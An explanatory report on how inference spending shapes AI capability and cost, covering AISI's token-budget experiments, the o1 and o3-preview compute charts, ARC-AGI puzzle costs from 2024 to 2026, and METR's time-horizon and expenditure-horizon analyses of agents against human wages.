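By 2026 the most informative experiments involved agents, models that work on a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published several. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular ran models on AISI's own cybersecurity tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. When the text grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary.

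Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which would be about 5 points per doubling. If that trend continued, which nobody has shown, another 30 points would take nearly 50 times as many tokens. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, so an attempt of that size might cost between $500 and $3,000.

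The post also describes how the expected cost of a success depends on the token budget for each attempt. With a very small budget, almost every attempt fails, so each success is expensive. The cost falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. In the formula for repeated attempts, the cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by p, and the budget affects both of these quantities. A user who sets the budget badly will overestimate how expensive the task is.

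AISI warned that its results covered only cybersecurity, and that its samples were large enough to detect the effect but too small for precise success rates. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI, extended the design to other fields. It ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five tests, five times per task under each of two conditions. In one, the software told the model whether each submitted answer was correct, and in the other it did not. The table compares results at the budget evaluators usually allow with results at the study's largest. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

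| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
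| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that models would gain little on the software tests from budgets larger than the usual ones. The last column suggests that this is true of SWE-Bench Pro but not of TerminalBench, where the budget rose by only about a third and all six models were still improving at the largest budget. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on 12 problems and varied by 11 points either way between models.

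They also investigated why newer models do better. For each task and model, they measured whether the model solved it in at least two attempts (reach), how often it did so (reliability), and how many tokens it wrote before solving it (efficiency). Newer models had greater reach on all six tests in this comparison, which included a set of cybersecurity tasks, and were more reliable on every test except HealthBench. They used fewer tokens on four of the six, with no clear change on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

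### Newer models gain more

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this line of work, reports that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones. For the best current models, the estimated 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The gap between old and new models also widened, so the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A test with a small fixed budget would therefore miss part of the progress. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

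Ruiloba Portilla found that the largest useful budget has grown over time, while the gain from each extra token shows no consistent trend. These findings are compatible because a model that keeps improving for longer gains more in total, even if each token adds no more than before. Gains also depend on the type of task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on offensive security tasks climbed steadily with spending, while the strongest models were close to their best on defensive tasks after about 20 tool calls.

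In the time-horizon results, twenty times the token budget allowed tasks seven times as long, so the tokens allowed per hour of human work almost tripled. That would mean long tasks need disproportionately more compute. But AISI also looked at the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. Token use rose with human time to a power between about 0.7 and 1, which would mean that tokens per hour stay constant or fall as tasks get longer. The two results measure different things, since reliable success needs far more compute than the luckiest attempt, and a business would usually care about reliability.

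A footnote to the same post adds that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions. These round numbers are hard to reconcile with the fitted power. A 40-hour week has 2,400 minutes, so even with a power of 1, a week-long task would need 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but going from thousands to billions is an increase of about a million times. The two agree only if "thousands" means more than 400,000. AISI describes this work as forthcoming, and until it appears, neither version is a reliable basis for predicting how many tokens a month-long task would need.

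### OpenAI's o1 chart and the price of reinforcement learning

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published a two-panel chart of accuracy on the AIME against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. One panel varied the compute used to answer the questions. The other varied the compute used for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

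Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) recounts the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison of the gains from inference and reinforcement learning. A hundred times more inference raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to about 66%. The gain from reinforcement learning was roughly half as large, so matching the effect of 100 times more inference would take the square of 100, or 10,000 times, more reinforcement learning. The rounded scores imply a smaller number, some 4,000 times, because at 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point gain takes about 3.6 orders of magnitude. Ord checked his figure against later OpenAI models and found them broadly consistent with it.

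Even at that rate, extra training can pay off if the model answers enough questions. Suppose the reinforcement learning cost $1 million and each answer cost 1 cent. Multiplying the training by 10,000 would cost $10 billion, while multiplying the inference by 100 would add 99 cents to every answer. The extra training would be cheaper only after about 10 billion answers. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord writes that reinforcement learning scales much worse than either inference or pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. He adds in a comment that he doesn't think the recent gains from reinforcement learning are sustainable.

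Epoch AI partly agrees. It accepts that adding inference often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning for tasks that a model can already do given enough inference. It also agrees that reinforcement learning brings new tasks within reach largely by making longer outputs productive, so the user still has to pay for them. The extra training might therefore not reduce the bill for each answer at all, which undermines the break-even calculation above.

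But Epoch AI doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Algorithms can also change the slope. In one study Epoch AI cites, a newer method of reinforcement learning improved more than twice as fast with compute as an older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient at first, when it was a small fraction of the total training cost.

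In both panels, scores also cannot rise above 100%, so a straight-line trend must flatten before reaching that limit. The slopes describe the middle of the score range on one contest and may not hold for harder problems.

### Tasks that nobody can check

Almost all of these experiments use problems whose answers a program can check, such as a number, code that passes tests or a formal proof. That choice makes the research possible, but it also favours the tasks where extra inference helps most.

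Brown and colleagues found that with 10,000 attempts at each MATH problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 98.4% of them. When the researchers had to pick one answer without knowing which was right, by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers, the best result was about 41%, less than a percentage point better than with 100 attempts. Automatic tests are also unreliable for some problems. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution, and for 35 of 122 programming contest problems, the tests rejected some solutions that were listed as correct.

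The results of the agent experiments also depend on whether answers are checked. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit repeatedly raised its score by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when it was not. Even the 9-point gain is generous, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most tests. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Similarly, naive revision turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones in Snell and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

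HealthBench comes closest to ordinary professional judgement, since doctors wrote the marking criteria and no test can settle the answer. A larger token budget also helped least on HealthBench. AISI expects weaker gains wherever feedback is missing, late or unreliable. One medical test is not much evidence for that, and its flat curve might partly reflect how another model graded the answers.

Repeated sampling also assumes that a failed attempt wastes only tokens. This is true of a mathematics problem or a program running in an isolated test environment. A negotiator who offends the other side cannot start again from the same position, and a company that sends a client a faulty contract may lose the client. For work like this, the chance of success on the first attempt matters most, and the experiments are least informative about it.

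## What ARC-AGI puzzles cost to solve, from 2024 to 2026

To measure how quickly an expensive task becomes cheap as models improve, researchers need to price the same kind of task repeatedly over several years. A test-time scaling curve doesn't show this because it keeps the model fixed. ARC-AGI, a family of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, comes close to providing such a record. ARC Prize, a non-profit he co-founded, tests new models on the puzzles and has published costs alongside scores since late 2024.

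### Puzzles for people

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. In every pair the same unstated rule turns one grid into the other, for example by making all the objects fall to the bottom. The solver has two tries to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say in *ARC Prize 2025* that the puzzles require only concepts that children typically acquire before the age of four, such as simple arithmetic and seeing a shape as one object. Models therefore don't fail for lack of expert knowledge.

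Two people who tried the hidden puzzles of the original set, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. ARC Prize (2025) reports lower scores for the average member of its human panel, who solved 64% of ARC-AGI-1 and 60% of a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. At least two people solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this standard may have let in some puzzles that are too hard for most people.

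In 2024 ARC Prize put the cost of a human solution at about $5 and said it had paid people that much. That figure is rough. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that each tester received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 per puzzle solved. Including the attendance fees, ARC Prize calculated a cost of $17 a puzzle for ARC-AGI-2, but thought the true limit was probably $2 to $5. Testers took 2.7 minutes on average to complete a puzzle, so $5 each works out at about $110 an hour. At $25 an hour, a puzzle would cost a little over $1.

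### The test of o3-preview

In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, OpenAI's then unreleased reasoning model, on 100 "semi-private" puzzles. ARC Prize does not publish these puzzles, but it sends them to companies' servers when it tests commercial models, so some may have leaked. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results for two settings that OpenAI requested. With 6 samples per puzzle, o3-preview scored 75.7%, used 33.5 million tokens in all, and cost an estimated $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 samples per puzzle, it scored 87.5%, used 5.7 billion tokens in all, and cost an estimated $4,560 a puzzle. The higher setting used about 172 times as much compute, according to ARC Prize. Toby Ord, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*, calculated that the model wrote about 43 million words per puzzle at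 that setting, nearly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

The higher setting cost about $453,000 more than the lower one and solved about 12 more puzzles. Each extra solution therefore cost roughly $38,000, compared with about $35 per solution at the lower setting. The extra compute roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. If failures kept falling along a power law, as they did in Brown and colleagues' experiments, halving them again would cost around $780,000 a puzzle. Two data points can't establish a power law, but they do show that further gains in accuracy had become much more expensive.

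Even at the high setting, o3-preview failed about 9% of a separate set of 400 public puzzles. In one that it failed, the solver has to draw lines between single blue squares and color any rectangle blue if a line crosses it. The programmer Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, thought the solution was obvious. Nobody knows whether each sample had a tiny chance of solving such puzzles or none at all.

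It is also unclear how o3-preview turned 1,024 samples into an answer. Chollet guessed that it searched through possible chains of reasoning while another model evaluated them. He pointed out that such an evaluator can go wrong on unfamiliar problems because it never runs the proposed rule to see whether it works.

### One token count and several prices

o3-preview was not for sale, so ARC Prize had to assume a price per token, and it changed the assumption twice. It first published a cost of $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles at the low setting, or about $60 per million tokens, and withheld the cost of the high setting. Willison estimated it at $1.15 million, or about $2,900 a puzzle, by multiplying the low-setting cost by 172.

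In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, an OpenAI model that it considered a closer match. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* that this raised the estimate for the high setting from about $3,000 a puzzle to about $30,000. In December 2025 ARC Prize adopted the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which gives the current estimate of $4,560. Chollet and colleagues' paper on ARC-AGI-2 gives estimates of $200 for the low setting and $20,000 for the high one.

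ARC Prize also appears to have missed a row when it last updated its table. It still lists the low-setting run on the public puzzles at $66,772, or $167 per puzzle, which is 111 million tokens at about $600 per million. At the o3-pro price, the run would cost about $8,900, or $22 per puzzle. On the same puzzles, the high setting used only 86 times as many tokens as the low one, about half the increase that the number of samples implies.

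All these dollar figures are based on assumed retail prices, because the model had no retail price. They are a poor guide to what the computing cost OpenAI, and they can change by a factor of ten without any change in the work done. This matters more when the estimate is close to the human price. At the low setting, the estimated cost is 4, 5 or 40 times that of a $5 human solution, depending on the token price. At the high setting, it is about 700 to 7,000 times as much, and no plausible price would have made that run competitive with a person.

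### Scores and costs through 2026

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize did not test a version without this training, so the effect of the training is unknown. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. It used less compute per question, and OpenAI said it had not trained this model directly on the puzzles. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* says it was also smaller. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a reliable score.

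By then ARC Prize had launched ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles often combine several interacting rules, and had removed puzzles that programs could solve by trying every possible rule. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with small games. The table covers all three sets. A dash means the source for the score gives no cost for that set. Each ARC-AGI-3 cost is the bill for a whole run divided by the 55 semi-private games.

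| Date | System | Set | Score | Cost per puzzle or game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Dec 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Apr 2025 | o3, medium effort | ARC-AGI-1 | 53% | – |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | $0.52 |
| Apr 2025 | o3, medium effort | ARC-AGI-2 | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| Mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ARC-AGI-2 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
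| Nov 2025 | NVARC (contest entry) | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Dec 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $31 |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 | ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | – |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | – |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | – |
| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% | – |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | $475 |
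| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | $342 |

ARC Prize verified the figure for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz covered it in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The model beat o3-preview's best score at about one nine-thousandth of the estimated price, and at a tenth of what ARC Prize said it paid people. That level of performance on ARC-AGI-1 therefore became affordable little more than a year after the o3-preview test.

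The price of solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles fell almost as steeply. When the benchmark launched in March 2025, ARC Prize estimated that o3-preview might score 15% to 20% with very high compute, at thousands of dollars a puzzle. By November, a team called NVARC had scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle, in a contest that allowed about $50 of computing per entry. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure was a projection and the contest used a different hidden set of puzzles.

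Spending more still raised scores in the meantime. ARC Prize (2025) verified a program by the company Poetiq that has a model draft a solution, check it and try again. The program raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. This loop suits ARC puzzles because a correct rule has to reproduce the example pairs, so a program can reject many wrong answers automatically. Seven months later, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls its cost per puzzle negligible.

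Some of the inference spending was unnecessary. Chollet and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle. The average cost per puzzle across a whole set includes much of this spending, so it overstates how much inference the easier puzzles require.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

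The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score measures how few actions the player needs compared with people, so Astra's 62.7% is not the share of games it won. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed how it calculates the human baseline because the original, the second-best human result, depended too much on luck.

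ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both test harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games and determines what information it keeps from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and the software condenses long conversations. Astra's best run with the Standard harness cost $26,098 for the whole set. Its best run with the Provider Adapter cost $18,817 and scored 37 points higher.

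More reasoning also made the Standard runs cheaper. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2% for $49,791, almost twice the cost of the run at maximum effort. With o3-preview, by contrast, a higher score took 172 times as much compute. Astra's runs probably cost more without reasoning because a model that plans badly makes more moves, and the user pays for each one. A setting that is cheaper per step can therefore cost more overall on tasks with many steps.

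ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had already reported that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said that such settings are acceptable if every customer can use them and testers report the settings and the cost.

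People are still much cheaper than Astra at these games. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 a session plus $5 for each completed game, and they attempted about nine games each, so a completed game cost about $18. Astra's cheaper run cost about 19 times as much.

Developers have since reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026, lists 100% on ARC-AGI-3 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The list omits costs and gives one score per model. For GPT-6 that score is the Provider Adapter result, so the newer models' scores may be too. On ARC-AGI-1, ten entries score exactly 98.5%. A flawed or ambiguous puzzle is a more likely cause of so many identical scores than a very difficult one.

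### Cheap tasks or a training target

On one reading of this record, tasks that needed thousands of dollars of inference in 2024 cost less than a dollar within two years, and other expensive tasks will probably get cheaper too. Several competing developers reached high scores on puzzles that ARC Prize had never published, and prices fell far below what people charge. On this reading, the high cost of o3-preview was a temporary feature of the first model to manage the task.

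The other reading is that developers, on purpose or not, trained their models for this benchmark, so the fall in price is specific to it. Chollet and colleagues believe that at least some of this training happened. ARC Prize sends each puzzle as lists of digits and never mentions colours, yet Gemini 3 Deep Think reasoned about "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC Prize's own displays use. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material. Keeping the test puzzles hidden doesn't prevent such training from helping, because they closely resemble the public ones. Chollet and colleagues could not say how much the training raised the scores.

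Two small systems show how much training for one kind of puzzle can help. NVARC got its 24% for 20 cents after training on large amounts of artificial data. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters, scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, nearly as much as Claude Opus 4 and more than the released o3. It has almost no general abilities, so a low price on these puzzles is weak evidence of a low price on other tasks.

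Scores also fell sharply each time ARC Prize released a new set. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Narrow training may not be the only reason for such drops, because ARC Prize designed each new set around what existing models could not do, which partly explains the low starting scores. ARC-AGI-3's games also require exploration and memory, which the earlier grid puzzles did not test.

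Results on unrelated puzzles would be better evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a comparison of Claude models on a separate set of puzzles called Witness, where Opus 5 improved, but by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that a few puzzles are not enough to judge how broad the improvement is, and that doing so would take detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks.

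The most direct way to test how much training on ARC material lowered the cost would be to train the same model with and without it, then compare scores and tokens per puzzle. The two versions of o3 are the closest existing comparison, but they also differed in size and in the compute they used. Only developers can run the full experiment properly. Outsiders could commission new puzzles from people who had not seen where current models fail, check that ordinary people solve them as often as the old ones, and test models whose training had already finished. If models did about as well on the new puzzles for about the same price, the fall in cost would be general. If the new puzzles cost dollars each and the old ones cents, the difference would measure how much of the saving came from training for the benchmark.

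ARC Prize expects AI to automate work reliably where the model already knows enough about the field and a program can check the results. Providing that knowledge and those checks takes expensive specialist labour, and ARC Prize thinks many, if not most, of the problems AI could automate are not yet worth the expense. A developer would readily pay it for bookkeeping, which has millions of customers. If only a few hundred people do a task, each in a slightly different way, the developer might never recover the cost of training, and users would keep paying for long reasoning on every attempt.

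## What AI agents cost per hour of human work replaced

An ARC puzzle takes a person a few minutes. Most paid work consists of longer tasks, and developers now sell agents that work for hours at a time. To compare an agent's price with a wage, researchers need tasks that people have been timed doing. The best-known collection of such tasks belongs to METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems.

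As Ord explains in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Kwa and colleagues at METR recorded how long people took to complete 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. They then ran each model on the tasks and fitted a curve of its success rate against human time. A model's time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when they published in 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes, but only 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Horizons were doubling about every seven months.

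A program scores every task, which makes the measure repeatable but probably too favorable to the agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole.

### Why the time horizon leaves out cost

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord recounts asking METR in 2025 what its runs had cost, so that he could plot cost against time horizon. METR told him that the totals would be misleading. The headline time horizon is meant to show the best performance a model can reach at any price, so METR gives the agent more tokens until its results stop improving, and doesn't mind overshooting. Some models had barely enough tokens to reach their plateau, while others had many times what they needed.

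As an agent's horizon grows, tasks at that horizon cost more even if the agent is no less efficient. An engineer charges about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task, so if the agent's cost also rises eightfold, the cost ratio stays the same. Ord therefore looks at hourly cost, which he defines as the cost of running a model on a task at its 50% horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. The horizon is the time a person would need for the task, however long the agent runs. If horizons and costs both triple every year, the hourly cost doesn't change. If costs grow faster, the best agents become worse value compared with people even as they become more capable.

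### Ord's hourly rates

METR's page for GPT-5 charts time horizon against spending per task, with one curve for people and one for each of several agents. Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. The human curve nearly follows such a line, at $120 an hour. The agents' curves rise steeply, then flatten.

Ord marks two points on each agent's curve. The sweet spot is where the hourly cost is lowest, which he finds by sliding a line of constant hourly cost until it just touches the curve. He says diminishing returns begin there, but the return on an extra dollar peaks a little earlier, while the average cost is still falling. The saturation point is where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the saturation point is closer to what METR's headline figures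 measure.

| Worker | Lowest hourly cost | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | about the same |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its final plateau begins |
| GPT-5 | – | $13 on 45-minute tasks, $120 on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 on 1.5-hour tasks, its full horizon |

At these rates, GPT-5 would cost about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, so a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much. o3 would cost $525 for a task that an engineer does for $180, and it would fail half the time.

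Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, METR's trend partly reflects inference spending that can't keep growing, and the practical use of agents will fall further behind the trend.

The trend depends heavily on the OpenAI models, which were much more expensive than the others. METR had estimated their prices from those of o1, and Ord warned that the true costs might be several times lower. He advised against relying too heavily on the finding that some agents cost as much as people. A similar METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, still shows that longer horizons come with more spending, but the gap between OpenAI's models and the rest is smaller. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord later described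 his result as only "weak evidence of a noisy trend". Epoch AI adds that he looked only at models that were the best available at release, so his analysis misses later falls in price.

### A second analysis of METR's runs

In 2026 an analyst reached the opposite conclusion from the token counts of METR's individual runs. The analyst used these counts and each model's average price to estimate the ratio of each run's cost to the cost of the human work. For each model, the analyst took the median ratio across the tasks it had solved that were 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as its own 50% horizon. For recent models the median was about 3%, or $3.60 per hour of human work if an engineer costs $120 an hour. The ratio showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

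The analyst also estimated how much a spending cap would slow progress. For each model, they calculated the longest task that it had at least a 50% chance of solving within the cap. After 2024, this horizon doubled about every three months, both without a cap and with a cap of 1/32 of the human cost.

This implies that tasks of this kind become affordable at the capped price soon after they become possible. If the cap halves the horizon, and the horizons with and without the cap both double every three months, the delay is three months. If the cap cuts the horizon to a quarter, the delay is six months. In the analyst's data, tighter caps shortened horizons only modestly, although some models no longer qualified at the tightest caps.

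The analyst attributes Ord's higher figures to his method. METR fits a single curve to tasks of all lengths, so solving a few eight-hour tasks lengthens a model's horizon, even if it stays under two hours. The spending on Ord's chart is the most an agent may use on any one task, and it has to be high enough to pay for those long successes. Ord then divides this budget by the much shorter horizon. For example, GPT-5's median successful run on tasks of one to two hours cost $1.29, but its horizon reaches that range only with a budget of more than $10. The analyst calculates that Ord's method overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

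### Spending caps and missing failures

The criticism of Ord's division is largely right, because a budget of $10 per task does not mean every task costs $10. But the range of 9 to 64 probably exaggerates the error, because it compares Ord's method with the median run. A company pays for all its runs, and a few very expensive ones can pull the average well above the median. The analyst also simplified the method by ignoring saturation points. With the analyst's prices, this version gives $5 to $59 an hour, so even the inflated figures are less than half of what an engineer costs. Ord's finding that some agents cost as much as people therefore depended at least partly on METR's estimated prices.

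The budget matters when an attempt fails. If GPT-5 spent $1.29 on each success and the full $10 on each failure, and succeeded half the time, each success would cost $11.29 on average, including one failed attempt. That is about nine times the cost of the successful run alone and close to the figure Ord's method gives. When the analyst included failures, costs rose noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spend heavily even on tasks they fail, but hardly changed for most other models.

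Counting only successes has a more serious weakness when estimating the cost of automating the hardest tasks, because it leaves out the tasks a model fails. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each cost $240 in wages, solves five for $7 each and fails the rest. The cost ratio among the successes is 3%, whether the other five needed $20 of inference, $2,000, or a better model. The analyst acknowledges that models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. To test this, they checked each model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it solves 80% of tasks, and still found costs well below the human price with no upward trend. Tasks at that horizon are much shorter, though, so the check is weak evidence about the hardest work.

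The second analysis is good evidence that horizons have grown without agents spending a growing share of the human wage. Later models cheaply solve many tasks that earlier ones failed. The analysis doesn't show what it would cost to complete the tasks they still fail, because METR did not give every agent a budget close to the human wage. In AISI's cybersecurity experiments, larger token budgets greatly extended the best models' horizons, which suggests that agents would solve some of those tasks with more spending.

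### The budget at which people do better

METR (2026) lists the lack of a budget as one limitation of its time horizon measure. It proposes a second measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress on a problem. Agents typically make more progress than people on budgets below this horizon and less on budgets above it.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia chips. Contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. METR used interviews with two leading contestants and a model's estimates of the effort behind each record to calculate that people need about 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

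METR then had six models work on the problem alone, starting from a record set in March 2026 and spending up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no progress that held up when METR retested it. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, an improvement people would have made for about $3,750. For the newer models, each doubling of spending brought a roughly similar gain, whereas people's progress was proportional to spending. Such an agent can be cheaper than people for the first improvements and far too expensive for later ones, the same pattern Ord saw in the time-horizon chart.

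The exact figures are uncertain because METR had to estimate the cost of human progress. If people could make a 1% improvement for $1,000, Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. Running experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs, with inference a smaller share. METR thinks its setup wasted a lot of computing but that a more efficient one would not have changed the results dramatically. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

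### The cost of starting again

A user can also handle a task beyond the agent's horizon by restarting after each failed attempt, as long as there is a way to tell that it failed. Ord's half-life model gives an estimate of the cost. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute the task would take a human, so if h is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

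If a task takes a human t hours and an agent's 50% time horizon is h hours, the agent needs an average of 2^(t/h) attempts to succeed, which is 1 divided by its chance of success. That is 2 attempts when t = h, 4 when t = 2h and 32 when t = 5h. The ratio of agent cost to human cost is therefore the ratio for a single attempt multiplied by 2^(t/h). If one attempt costs 3% of the human price, 32 attempts cost 96%, so the agent roughly breaks even at five times its horizon.

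*Agent economics*, an estimate posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the half-life model to argue that lower prices can do little to lengthen the tasks agents are worth using for. An agent with a one-hour horizon whose attempts cost 3% of the human price breaks even on five-hour tasks. Making it ten times cheaper extends this to a little over eight hours, while a horizon ten times as long extends it to 50.

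The estimate of 32 attempts is pessimistic because it assumes that the agent runs to the end even after a fatal mistake. If the agent noticed each mistake immediately and started again, the expected amount of work would be (h/ln 2) × (2^(t/h) − 1). For t = 5h, that is about 45h, or nine times the length of the task.

Saving intermediate progress reduces the cost much more. Suppose the user divides the same task into five parts, each of length h, checks each part and retries only the ones that fail. Each part takes two attempts on average, so the whole task takes 10h of work, compared with 160h for 32 complete attempts. With n equal parts, the expected work is t × 2^(t/(nh)). If longer tasks are divided into more parts of the same length, the cost per hour of human work no longer rises with task length. This only works if the task can be divided, each part can be checked reliably, and the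 finished parts fit together. It would fail, for example, if a bad design decision on the first day caused no trouble until the last.

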